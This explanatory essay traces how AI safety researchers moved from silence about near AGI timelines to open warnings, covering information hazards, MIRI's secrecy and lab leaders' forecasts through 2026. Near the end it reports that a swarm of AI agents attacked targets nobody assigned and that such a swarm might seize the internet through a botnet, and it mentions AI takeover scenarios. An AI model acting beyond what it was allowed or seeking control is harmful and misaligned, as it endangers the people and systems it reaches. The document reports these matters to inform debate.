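# From silence to open warning: how AI safety advocates came to say publicly that AGI may be near, 2022–2025

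## Why AI safety researchers kept quiet about how near AGI might be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. AI safety researchers, who try to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, care about when it might arrive because that determines how long they have to prepare. Until about 2021, many of them avoided saying in public how soon they expected AGI, partly because they feared the news would attract more people to building it and so bring it closer. That restraint weakened between 2022 and 2025, and forecasts that AGI was a few years away reached a mass audience. People in the field still disagree about whether the silence protected anyone and whether the later warnings helped.

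An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when AGI, or some other named milestone, arrives. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2018 and a 50% chance by 2028. Participants recalled his forecast in a 2019 thread under a question from the user riceissa on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field debates. The term "short timelines" covers two different beliefs: that AGI is likely within about ten years, or that it is at least quite possible. Someone who gives it a 10% chance of arriving that soon may still spend most of their working time on that case, because it leaves the least time to prepare, and colleagues can then wrongly conclude that they expect AGI within ten years.

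### How true information can do harm

Researchers who argued for silence took their terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information. He classified these hazards partly by what is communicated. A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon is a data hazard. The idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb is an idea hazard, because a well-prepared team can work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone raises the risk just by drawing attention to a possibility already in the open literature.

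Attention hazards arise because an adversary has countless ways to do harm and limited time to search through them, so anyone who points out the few most potent ones makes the search easier. Bostrom therefore argued that further talk about an idea can do damage even when the idea is already public. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects aimed at the long-term future, included an example in its digest of writing on the subject: for years anyone could have poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, but cases came all at once after publicity.

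AGI fits this pattern imperfectly, because the adversary in these examples means harm, whereas an entrepreneur who hears that AGI is near may mean well and still add to the danger. Bostrom catalogued the harms of information without weighing them against its benefits, so he was not making a general argument for keeping quiet. He also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because people infer that a guarded idea must be valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

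### From a warning to faster development

Those who kept quiet about timelines seldom published their full reasoning, which is awkward for anyone reconstructing it but at least consistent of them. Pieced together from what they and their colleagues did write, the argument runs like this:

1. A credible person says that AGI is near.
2. A capable outsider, who had not given AGI much thought, takes the claim seriously.
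3. The outsider brings money or talent to building it.
4. Development speeds up, and safety work does not.

A stranger's prediction influences almost nobody, so the argument for silence applies most strongly to people with good reputations and inside knowledge, who are also the people best placed to inform the public.

The outsider's change of mind matters because doubt keeps people from trying. Bostrom observed that merely demonstrating a nuclear bomb gives others valuable information, because it shows them that such a bomb is possible. A forecast is much weaker evidence than an explosion, but it might be enough to prompt an investor who had never considered AGI to look into it.

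It is less obvious that safety work would fall behind. An outsider who hears the same warning might fund safety research instead, and ten recruits would help a tiny field far more than a large industry. A defender of silence can answer that safety research needs time more than people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was then trying to clarify the basic concepts of the problem, work it called deconfusion. In a 2018 update, which a participant quoted in riceissa's thread, MIRI wrote that this work had less chance of influencing AI research if AGI was already close. If such work has to be done in sequence, new recruits cannot make up for having fewer years to do it.

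Nonlinear's digest contains a formula that helps to locate the disagreement. If the only thing that counts is the chance of human extinction, then the value of a public statement is

V = ΔI − ΔIH

where ΔI is the gain in the probability of survival from better preparation, and ΔIH is the added probability of catastrophe from people who put the information to bad use. Someone who doubted in 2017 that the public could do anything useful with a timeline would set ΔI near zero, and then even a very small ΔIH argues for silence. Nobody had measured either term. Uncertainty gave a further reason to wait, because a researcher can publish a withheld forecast next year but cannot take back a published one. Waiting has its own price, though, if the forecast is right: a warning about a near date loses value with every year that it stays in a drawer.

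### A date, the reasons for it, and a call to act

"Talking about timelines" can mean at least three things, which people in the debate often fail to distinguish. A researcher can give a forecast, such as a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, explain the technical reasons for it, or urge someone to act on it.

Researchers worried more about revealing their technical reasons for expecting AGI soon than about revealing the date they expected it. A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity on LessWrong in 2019, explained this with the example of someone who expects AGI soon because technologies X and Y might fit together neatly. Publishing that reason would tell engineers what to try next, making the forecast more likely to come true. The same writer thought that secrecy about whether nuclear weapons were possible had been sensible for similar reasons.

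A date alone contains no such instructions. Nonlinear's digest recommends considering control over information itself only when it is both potent, meaning it could have a large effect, and rare, meaning other people haven't already worked it out and won't soon. A short timeline was hardly rare by 2017, since Legg had given his six years earlier. A new argument about which techniques would scale, or which two methods to combine, could have been both potent and rare. So the case for withholding technical reasons was much stronger, on the silent researchers' own terms, than the case for withholding a date.

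The separation is not perfect, because when a well-informed person gives a surprising date and declines to explain it, listeners may look for the explanation themselves. Another participant in the 2019 debate compared this to the American Space Shuttle. The official claim that the Shuttle would save money was implausible, so Soviet planners assumed the Americans had a secret use in mind and built a copy to be ready when they learned what it was. If there had been a secret use, they might well have found it by asking what the Americans knew. A date from a respected laboratory could likewise prompt others to ask what the laboratory knows.

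One critic of secrecy proposed a compromise in which researchers would publish their whole probability distribution, say that Z% of their reasoning rests on technical views they will keep private, and explain the other (100 − Z)%. The part they explain might consist of base rates and similar evidence that needs no inside knowledge. The critic conceded that even this could help some AI developers understand their field better, but thought the harm would be small. The mechanism described above seems to give no reason to reject the proposal, except where the speaker is so eminent that the number alone would influence investment.

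A call to act carries its own risk, which depends on what the speaker asks for. The same predicted date for AGI can support either slowing down or building it before others do. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote in 2019 that she had been party to conversations in which people feared that others would soon build AGI carelessly and concluded that "we" had to build it first. They added that "we" must discuss the matter in private so that the others did not get the wrong ideas. Such reasoning encourages race dynamics, the pressure to develop AI faster and with less care for fear of a rival. Silence toward outsiders did nothing to prevent this, because the reasoning can spread in private conversations.

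### What people remembered of the norm

There is little evidence that researchers discouraged one another from discussing when AGI might arrive, and all of it is testimony. The 2019 thread was part of a public question-and-answer session held by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit close to MIRI. In it, riceissa said they had heard from at least two sources that the leaders of MIRI and CFAR expected AGI very soon and thought disaster was likely, and asked whether this was true.

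The longest reply came from a participant who remembered "something of a hush" about timelines in the wider network of people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), beginning around the time of the second AI conference held by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Since then, the participant had met frightened people who spoke in hushed tones but rarely explained their fear. The participant said many well-informed people would "explicitly recommend not sharing information about timelines", and had in mind people at OpenAI, MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. The participant could not recall ever discussing timelines with anyone at CFAR.

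Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, described the same period from the inside. At that conference, held at Asilomar in California in early 2017, she heard another attendee say that a "short timelines bug" was going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AGI would come in 5 to 15 years. MIRI's leaders came to share the belief, and MIRI grew secretive. It told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on; an executive would put them in touch if their projects overlapped.

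Taylor's most direct evidence is that people she did not name discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. They argued that a real conversation about the topic among rationalists (the community around LessWrong) would make AI come sooner and so make it more dangerous. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it was. Someone replying as her former employer accepted that she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them.

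These are two people's recollections, written nearly three and nearly five years after the conference, and Taylor wrote as a critic of the institutions she described. Nobody surveyed the field, so it is not known how many researchers received such advice or how many followed it.

The silence was also only partial. Participants in the thread pointed out that MIRI had said publicly that its research staff now thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, said in March 2016 that he could not name a year, but that his behaviour implied a planning horizon of 8 to 40 years. riceissa had already read these statements and replied that they did not sound like the private reports, which was the reason for asking. The discrepancy suggests that people were holding something back, though the private reports are hearsay.

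Some people kept quiet for reasons other than concern for the world. The participant who described the silence guessed that a substantial part of it came from companies such as DeepMind, which had visitors sign non-disclosure agreements and made employees seek permission for blog posts about AI. Reputation probably played a part too. Bostrom noted that serious academics may avoid subjects that attract crackpots, for fear of looking flaky. He classed this as an information hazard because raising such a subject can damage the speaker's reputation, whatever they say about it. It is difficult for outsiders to tell whether an academic is keeping quiet for the sake of their career or out of concern for humanity.

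### Early objections to secrecy

The same participant worried most about how secrecy affected beliefs inside the network. Many people there seemed to have adopted short timelines because they saw their leaders become alarmed. Economists call this an information cascade, in which each person reasonably copies those ahead until a crowd holds a belief that hardly anyone has checked. The participant had seen it happen at British railway stations. After a cancellation, a few passengers see the replacement platform on the board and start walking, and within moments fifty people are following them.

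Deferring to other people's timelines is sensible if someone has examined the evidence, but the people others deferred to declined to say what they had found, even though others were making plans based on it. One person quoted in the thread wrote that timelines could become short enough to make saving for retirement pointless. Without open discussion, rumours spread. An anonymous post alleged that MIRI's leaders had adopted a single outside researcher's timelines on trust, a claim that one participant in the thread called "not even remotely reasonable". Another admitted they had half believed a version of it for about two years because they had heard little to contradict it.

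Taylor's essay *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019) questioned the motives behind short timelines. It opened with an unnamed AI organisation that claimed that AGI would probably come within 20 years, that many of the reasons for thinking so were secret, and that they were secret because publishing them would help others build AGI even sooner. Outsiders can't test these claims, so a donor can only trust them or decline to give, and an organisation that raises money on the urgency of its work gains if the donor trusts them. Taylor argued that such pressures pushed beliefs across the field toward short timelines, and she pointed to a survey in which 73% of technology executives gave a date for AGI within ten years.

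Several readers objected to the word "scam" for what might be honest but biased reasoning. Some added that one could write an equally persuasive essay about bias in the other direction. Many AI researchers remembered the AI winters, when funding collapsed after inflated promises, and regarded long timelines as the respectable view. Other readers said that most of the people they knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits. Others replied that nonprofits also benefit from announcing a great danger they can advise on. These arguments could not settle when AGI would come, since a forecaster with bad incentives may still be right. Six years later, one participant who had been wary of the hype conceded that AI's boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right in 2019 that people underrated AI.

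Other critics argued that the silence would do harm, whatever its motives. Safety researchers who never exposed their reasoning to outsiders would be wrong more often, and would then work on the wrong problems. Each newcomer would have to rederive the arguments or guess whom to trust. Without shared knowledge, researchers would find it harder to coordinate, and other AI researchers would think less of a field whose central claim they had to take on faith.

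Defenders of discretion replied that an honest researcher cannot justify her silence when explaining why a topic is dangerous would itself reveal the danger. They argued that a community that treats such silence as a sign of fraud penalises her for being careful. One proposal was for an intermediary trusted by both sides to hear the secret reasons and report whether they held up. A sceptic doubted that such people existed, because widely trusted people often owed that trust to private information of their own. By 2021 some participants were asking whether there were any secrets left to protect.

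## How the silence loosened, from 2021 to early 2023

In October 2021 Jessica Taylor's essay *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* reopened the argument over secrecy. A commenter quoted the advice Taylor had received against publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, and asked whether anyone believed the reasoning behind it and would defend it. The commenter suspected that public talk of timelines among rationalists had almost no effect on when AGI would arrive, but could help safety researchers reason about something their plans depended on.

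A second commenter partly defended the silence. This commenter thought that discussion of short timelines had influenced research on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size, training data and computing power, and that this research had encouraged OpenAI to train far larger models. If so, talking about short timelines had already sped up AI development, as the silent researchers feared it would. The commenter didn't think the effect was huge, and still guessed that open discussion had done more good than harm.

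The first commenter answered that such caution made sense in 2017 but no longer did: "The horse has left the barn." Anyone could now read about OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and an executive who wasn't moved by those was unlikely to change course because of one more LessWrong post. Another reader remarked that there could be more than one horse. The defender replied that many companies could still join in, because the vast majority of AI companies still did not take seriously the scaling hypothesis, the idea that making existing kinds of neural network much larger will get them most of the way to general intelligence.

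The two sides were closer than the metaphor suggests. The first commenter agreed that publishing a technical reason for short timelines could be dangerous if the reason was obscure, or if it was well known but not widely accepted and the author had new evidence for it. A third participant gave the small example of an idea they had around 2014, that software for manipulating images might work on songs because a song's frequencies can be laid out as a picture. The first similar paper they knew of appeared in 2018. They could not tell whether posting the idea in 2014 would have made that work happen sooner, since the idea might have been poor or nobody might have acted on it.

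The first commenter thought the secret was already out, but still hesitated over famous people telling a mass audience. If a celebrated AI researcher or a politician wrote a prominent op-ed saying that a focused project could build AGI today, the commenter thought, that might contribute to a worldwide sprint. The writing that loosened the norm over the following year mostly appeared on forums.

### Kokotajlo's story and MIRI's chat logs

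In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, posted *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined year-by-year history of AI from 2022 to 2026. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote the most plausible 2023 he could, and repeated the process. He wanted to avoid choosing an ending first and arranging events to reach it. He said he published it because the exercise had taught him what he found plausible, because most discussion of the future was too abstract, and because he hoped for feedback and for rival stories from other people. He did not give warning the public as a reason.

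A crosspost was titled *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, indicating that Kokotajlo roughly expected these events, but the published story left out the ending. In a note written after ChatGPT's release, he explained that his median date for AGI had been about 2029 and that AI took over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027. He had found takeover difficult to write about and wanted to get the earlier years online first. He thought many readers who expected AGI in 20 years or more had found the story reasonable without noticing what it implied. When he introduced *AI 2027*, the scenario he published with Scott Alexander and others in 2025, he said he had "chickened out".

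Kokotajlo left out the alarming date but described a technical path in some detail, which was nearly the reverse of what advocates of discretion had recommended. Developers would take a large pretrained model, make it one component of a bigger system, and train the whole system by trial and reward until it could act as an agent. It is unknown whether any engineer learned something from this. The story did well as a forecast. *Introducing AI 2027*, an essay from one of his later collaborators, judged him right about nearly everything apart from some dates and an expected wave of AI propaganda. Kokotajlo also predicted that by 2023 almost half of the AI risk community would expect some point of no return by 2030, partly because of the uncanny experience of talking to chatbots.

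Kokotajlo gave his own date elsewhere, in a LessWrong comment that opens *It's been a year, what do my timelines look like now?* He put his median at 2030 and explained that the years up to 2025 had become less likely because, past a certain scale, a company can't just spend more money and someone has to build more chip factories first.

MIRI's change was more striking because it had become so secretive. On 11 November 2021 it published *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (MIRI, 2021), an edited transcript of a chat that September in which invited guests questioned Yudkowsky anonymously. He told them that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought the main obstacle was technical. Even if a few careful projects coordinated, he expected somebody else to build a lethal AGI between three months and two years later,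 before the careful projects had learned to make their own both safe and powerful enough to prevent it. He suggested that people try to "die with more dignity", meaning that they should do good work that would leave humanity better placed if his pessimistic model was wrong somewhere.

The chat contained little about dates, so MIRI prefaced it with a passage by its researcher Nate Soares. Soares gave AGI an 85% chance of arriving by 2070, but added that he would not be all that shocked to learn that some group had reached the brink of AGI. He said such news might come in 20 years, or 10, or 2. He pointed out that 15 years earlier people had cited image recognition and Go as evidence that AGI was far away. AI could now do both, and the barriers people still named had become vague.

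MIRI then released a series of conversations from that autumn with researchers at other organisations, leaving them raw to give outsiders a relatively unfiltered view. The subjects included forecasting methods. Yudkowsky attacked the "biological anchors" approach of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which estimates when AGI will arrive by comparing the computing power needed to train it with benchmarks from biology. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky replied that her report gave a soft upper bound on the date, not a best guess. Yudkowsky himself named no year because he believed it would be hard to predict how far off AGI was. MIRI had made public its despair about the technical problem, but its leaders' timelines remained almost as imprecise as before.

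Readers asked why MIRI hadn't published such logs earlier. One guessed that it now valued "credible public pessimism" more than it feared hinting at powerful ideas, but allowed that perhaps nobody had thought of publishing them before. A reply from MIRI's side said the organisation had mostly withdrawn from view between 2018 and 2020 to concentrate on research, and had spent little time comparing views with others. Some of what looked like secrecy from outside may therefore have been a result of that focus on research.

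Yudkowsky still did not advocate openness in general. One guest asked whether it was hopeless to try to make AI projects harder everywhere by stirring up public fear. He replied that this might gain three months or two years but lose a great deal of goodwill, and that officials might channel the fear into building their own AGI first. The guest objected that public hostility had delayed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that nobody had steered that hostility, and that it had ruled out even good uses and pushed the science into other countries.

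He also wanted AI companies to publish less. He described the time remaining before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up to earn status. He said a quiet internal result uses up the least, announcing it uses up more, and publishing the method, the code and finally the trained model uses up more still. He wished companies such as DeepMind would let researchers keep discoveries to themselves and still win promotion. MIRI was publicising its pessimism and calling for technical secrecy in the same document.

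### Louder warnings in 2022

Yudkowsky brought the phrase about dignity to a larger readership on 1 April 2022, when he announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity die with dignity. Because it was April Fools' Day, readers could treat the post as a joke if they preferred. He proposed measuring dignity by the log odds of survival, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that humanity survives. On that scale, raising p from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about as much as raising it from 10% to 18%, so work on a nearly hopeless problem can still be worth doing. In June he published "AGI Ruin", a list of more than forty reasons to expect attempts to control AGI to fail. Both posts addressed people who already knew the subject, and neither depended on a particular date for AGI.

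In April 2022, a less prominent writer posted on LessWrong urging the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funded much of AI safety, to pull the "short-timelines fire alarm". The writer thought that a run of new research results had made a very near AGI plausible enough to justify changing plans at once. This was seven months before ChatGPT, and the writer was asking leaders to act publicly on a belief that many had treated as a private matter. The post's title now includes the word "RETRACTED".

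That summer, Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) remarked, almost in passing, that "We are not many years off from AGI", and set out how staff must protect anything that could speed its arrival. Conjecture worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Staff had to class each project as secret, private or public, with secret as the default for any project that might conceivably advance AI capabilities. They could not even reveal that Conjecture was interested in a published technique for training networks faster, because that would draw attention to the technique, a risk Bostrom called an attention hazard.

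The policy included a calculation showing why a small company could not trust everybody with every secret. If each person independently keeps all the secrets with probability q, then n people all keep them with probability qⁿ. For 30 people, that is 74% if q is 99%, 21% if q is 95%, and 4% if q is 90%. Conjecture published the policy partly so that people could blame it if it broke its own rules, and partly so that other organisations could adopt compatible policies and share information more safely.

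In August Cotra, a respected forecaster at a large funder, publicly reported that her median date for transformative AI had moved from about 2050 to about 2040. By transformative AI she meant AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She was updating the estimate in a long report she had published two years earlier, and she listed several separate changes to her model that brought the date closer.

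In September another LessWrong author went further. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* gave a median estimate of about 2030 and explained the technical observations behind it. One was that GPT-3's abilities were more impressive because it had to produce each piece of its output with a fixed amount of computation and no learned memory of earlier runs. People had once wanted to withhold this kind of explanation, but it was published before ChatGPT was released.

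### Resistance after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Less than three weeks later, Campos (2022), in *AGI timelines in governance*, advised against publicising the risks of AGI to the general public if AGI was likely before 2030. He gave a 60% probability that this advice was more useful if AGI came before 2030 than if it came later.

Campos argued that it was hard to explain why AI is dangerous without explaining why it is powerful, and that a government that learned about the power might decide to build AGI itself. If AGI was decades away, governments would find out anyway, so advocates might as well emphasise the danger. If it was less than eight years away, he thought there was probably too little time for warnings to shift public opinion and lead to strong laws, but enough time for them to start a race between governments.

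A writer who was preparing a book on uncontrollable AI disagreed. The writer argued that anyone inclined to build AGI was already trying, and that advances in AI attracted such people far more than discussion of its dangers did. The writer added that it was probably already too late to hide the possibility of AGI when Arthur C. Clarke wrote *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Campos replied that very few people at an industry summit two months earlier had heard of GPT-3. He reckoned that the largest training runs cost no more than $200 million, whereas a country like France could put $50 billion into AGI and shorten timelines considerably. He urged the writer to address scientists instead, since AI researchers cared more about the opinion of their peers. He thought the public would find misuse easier to grasp than an accident, and that a government that feared misuse by China would conclude that it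 had to build AGI first.

Campos had the stronger case about how little officials knew, at least until November 2022. But he had limited his advice to the case where governments knew little about AGI. If they were already discussing it, he wrote, talking about accidental risks was probably a good strategy. He admitted in the comments that he did not yet know how policymakers had reacted to ChatGPT, and that nearly everyone who mattered might become aware of AGI in 2023. His conclusion could therefore stop applying within a few months, even for readers who accepted his whole argument.

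Four days after Campos's post, Katja Grace, who led the research group AI Impacts, published "Let's think about slowing down AI". She argued that people in AI safety had too quickly dismissed slowing AI development as impossible or as hostile to colleagues at AI companies. She pointed to other valuable technologies that societies had held back, including nuclear power and the genetic modification of humans, the example Yudkowsky's guest had raised. She was writing for her own field, and her case did not require AGI to be close. It still affected the argument about silence, because a warning is more useful if listeners can do something besides join the race.

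Early in 2023 several Conjecture employees, writing for themselves, stated the short-timelines view as bluntly as anyone had. They saw a significant chance of AGI within five years and said they knew of no obstacle likely to take more than six months of serious effort to overcome. They published because people were reliably surprised to hear this in private. They urged readers to ask researchers at AI companies whether they favoured racing toward AGI, and to pass on the answers, since silence helps people who tell different listeners different things. But they asked anyone who believed a major technical obstacle remained to say so without naming it.

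Because of the request, readers could say that they disagreed but not explain why, so the claim that no obstacles remained went largely untested. One reader complied but offered to bet that ten authors from the leading machine-learning conferences could together name more than ten distinct obstacles, which would mean there was little to hide. Another, who had worked in AI on and off since 1979, agreed that AGI was close but believed that one obstacle remained and would not name it. After someone else published a long post about that obstacle, this reader saw no further point in keeping quiet and revealed that it concerned the ability of AI systems to act as agents.

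### Why people began to speak

Progress in the models is the most obvious cause. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had argued early that scaling would work, recalled that in 2020 most readers had thought the GPT-3 paper disappointing and the model a waste of money. Two years later, few people still held that opinion. Soares, Cotra and the September 2022 post all cited recent advances to explain their dates.

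Shorter timelines cannot fully explain why people began to publish their views. Around 2017, the belief that AGI was near had made MIRI more secretive, so something else must also have changed since then.

MIRI probably became more open because it lost hope in its own research. Keeping quiet made sense while the organisation thought that extra years would let it solve the technical problem. By late 2021 Yudkowsky knew of no promising line of work that more time would help, so he had less to lose by being candid, and candour might attract researchers with better ideas. The timing and what he told his guests both fit this explanation. But despair did not make him want a public campaign, and it does not explain the openness of Kokotajlo, who presented his story as a forecasting exercise, or Cotra, whose update was a routine scholarly revision.

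The sense that the secret was out explains more of the cases, as long as we distinguish who already knew it. LessWrong readers had seen short timelines for years, and by 2021 they could find the evidence in published papers. Kokotajlo said his timelines had shortened mostly because of public information, even though he had since seen private work at OpenAI. Most companies had not yet drawn the same conclusion, and many officials had hardly heard of the technology. A researcher could therefore post a predicted date for AGI on a forum in 2021 and still oppose an op-ed without contradiction, as the first commenter under Taylor's essay did.

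The first disclosures came before ChatGPT, but its release weakened the remaining case for not telling the public, because millions of people could now try the technology themselves. The posts described here are the prominent ones from the period, and nobody counted the researchers who stayed silent. Even so, the trend toward openness is clear. The audience changed in March 2023, when an open letter addressed to people who had never visited LessWrong asked AI companies to pause.

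## The argument that AI company leaders had already said it

A month before that letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly said much of what some safety researchers had kept to themselves. He wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) that the company was trying to build AGI and would act as if the risks were existential. Safety advocates who wanted to speak out could now ask what their colleagues were still protecting by staying silent.

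They seldom set the argument out in full. The commenter who wrote in 2021 that the horse had left the barn made part of it, as did the writer who told Campos in 2022 that anyone inclined to build AGI was already trying. Kokotajlo came close in 2025, in an interview that the journalist Jasmine Sun published as *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* on jasmi.news, when he said that companies wanting an excuse to race would find one without *AI 2027*. Put in order, with the gaps filled in, the argument goes like this:

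1. Silence about near AGI helps only if it keeps the idea from people who would act on it by joining the race.
2. The heads of the best-known AI companies now tell those people that AGI is near.
3. So a safety advocate who keeps quiet withholds nothing from them.
4. Meanwhile, everyone else hears about AGI mainly from the people building it.

If all four steps are true, the advocate gains nothing by staying silent and loses the chance to influence what the public hears. The third step, that an advocate's warning tells potential builders nothing new, is the most open to doubt. It is a reconstruction, since none of these writers claims it outright. The fourth is closer to what Sun and Kokotajlo said. Sun said that as a reporter she relied on what people in the field made public, and that whoever picks up the phone or writes a blog post has a large effect on journalism and policy. Kokotajlo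 called it an open secret that many employees of AI companies expected something like his scenario and were too busy making it happen to write about it.

### What the leaders said, 2023 to 2025

In his 2023 post, Altman defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". He wrote that it might come soon or in the distant future, and that progress could stall. But he added that many people at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. They expected that if it came early, developers would find it easier to coordinate and a new system would have less spare computing power to exploit all at once. The researchers who stayed silent had worried about outsiders hearing that AGI was near, but OpenAI was now telling the public that an early arrival might be safer.

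Nate Soares of MIRI commented on Altman's draft, which shows how far relations had moved since MIRI told its researchers not to ask one another about their work. Another reader replied to the published version that AGI arriving early helps coordination only if somebody is trying to coordinate. That reader also thought that releasing ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more willing to give a range. At a Wall Street Journal event in May 2023, he said AGI could be a few years away, maybe within a decade. In March 2025 he told reporters in London to expect it in five to ten years, so two years of rapid progress had not obviously shortened his estimate. His definition of AGI was strict, requiring a system to have all the complicated capabilities that people have.

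In May 2023, Altman and two colleagues wrote that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days (!)", though it could take longer (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Two thousand days from then falls in March 2030 and five thousand in mid-2038, so the phrase commits him to less than it seems to. TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $6 billion at the time.

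He also described the dangers differently. In 2015 he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In "The Intelligence Age" he did not mention extinction, and the only drawback he specified was upheaval in the labour market.

A month later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on what could go right with AI. He thought the term AGI was imprecise and full of science-fiction baggage, so he wrote instead of "powerful AI", or a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He said it could come "as early as 2026", though it could also take much longer. The rest of the essay described what such AI might do, including 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, so an entrepreneur who had never thought about AGI would have found both a possible date for it and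 a reason to pursue it.

On 5 January 2025, Altman (2025) went further in *Reflections*, writing that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was starting to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. VentureBeat (2025) noted that he gave no timeline for AGI, and it is unclear which traditional understanding he meant. TIME quoted OpenAI's older definition, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which is a stricter standard than being "generally smarter". Fortune (2025) reported that two weeks later, after employees' teasers had led some enthusiasts to believe that OpenAI had already built AGI, Altman told his followers to cut their expectations by a factor of 100.

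In June, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He expected systems that could produce novel insights in 2026, and thought robots that could do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. AI tools were already helping researchers make better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems build more capable successors. The companies already in the race seemed to need little persuading. That same month, Altman claimed that Meta was offering his staff $100 million signing bonuses, according to Fortune (2025).

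In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026, and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These goals cover one kind of work and are not forecasts of AGI, but they would give a competitor a clear reason to hurry.

These statements are hard to compare because each man was predicting something different and the meaning of AGI kept changing. The commentator Glenn Lockwood, who keeps notes on such predictions, recorded Altman calling AGI "not a super-useful term" in 2025. The Decoder reported that OpenAI came to treat AGI's arrival as a continuous process with no single moment of breakthrough. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines AGI more strictly than Altman does, as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on difficult projects that take months. An investor deciding whether to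 enter the industry probably won't ask which definition the leaders meant, but anyone checking later whether they were right will need to know.

### Warnings from the companies in 2026

In 2026 Amodei wrote more about danger and addressed governments more directly. He began in January with the essay "The Adolescence of Technology". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Quartz quoted Amodei's claim that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether it had the maturity to wield it. Quartz also said the essay served to position his company. Later in the year, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He wrote that in four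 years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His two reasons were that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had told them to attack. According to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical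 levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Neither had endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed, and the companies were still raising capital to build more powerful systems. Even so, by the autumn of 2026 the second premise was hard to dispute, because anyone who followed the industry had heard its leaders say that something momentous was a few years away at most.

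### What one more warning can add

The argument is right that a new warning draws fewer people into the race if most of them have already heard that AGI is near. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people have enough money or talent to make a difference to the race, and that 95% of them have already heard the claim from a lab. A new warning can bring the news to at most the other 50. If one in ten people who come to believe the claim then joins the race, the warning adds at most 5 people, compared with up to 100 if nobody had heard the claim before.

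In the formula from the debate over silence, V = ΔI − ΔIH, the added risk ΔIH is now a twentieth of what it was. The gain from better preparation, ΔI, may not have fallen, because a legislator who has never read Altman's blog can learn as much from the warning as before. A statement that was too dangerous to publish in 2017 could therefore be worth publishing in 2025, even if its author's values and timeline had not changed.

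But this argument works only if builders have heard more of the leaders' statements than everyone else has. If those statements have also reached voters and legislators, repeating them does less good as well as less harm. Builders are probably better informed, since investors and engineers follow chief executives' blogs for work and most voters do not. Nobody appears to have measured the gap, though, and it must have narrowed during 2026, when newspapers around the world carried the leaders' warnings.

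### People who heard the claim and did not believe it

People who hear a claim from someone who profits by it may not believe it. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer, so its head, Satya Nadella, was as well placed as anyone outside OpenAI to hear Altman's message. Yet in June 2023 he told WIRED that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast".

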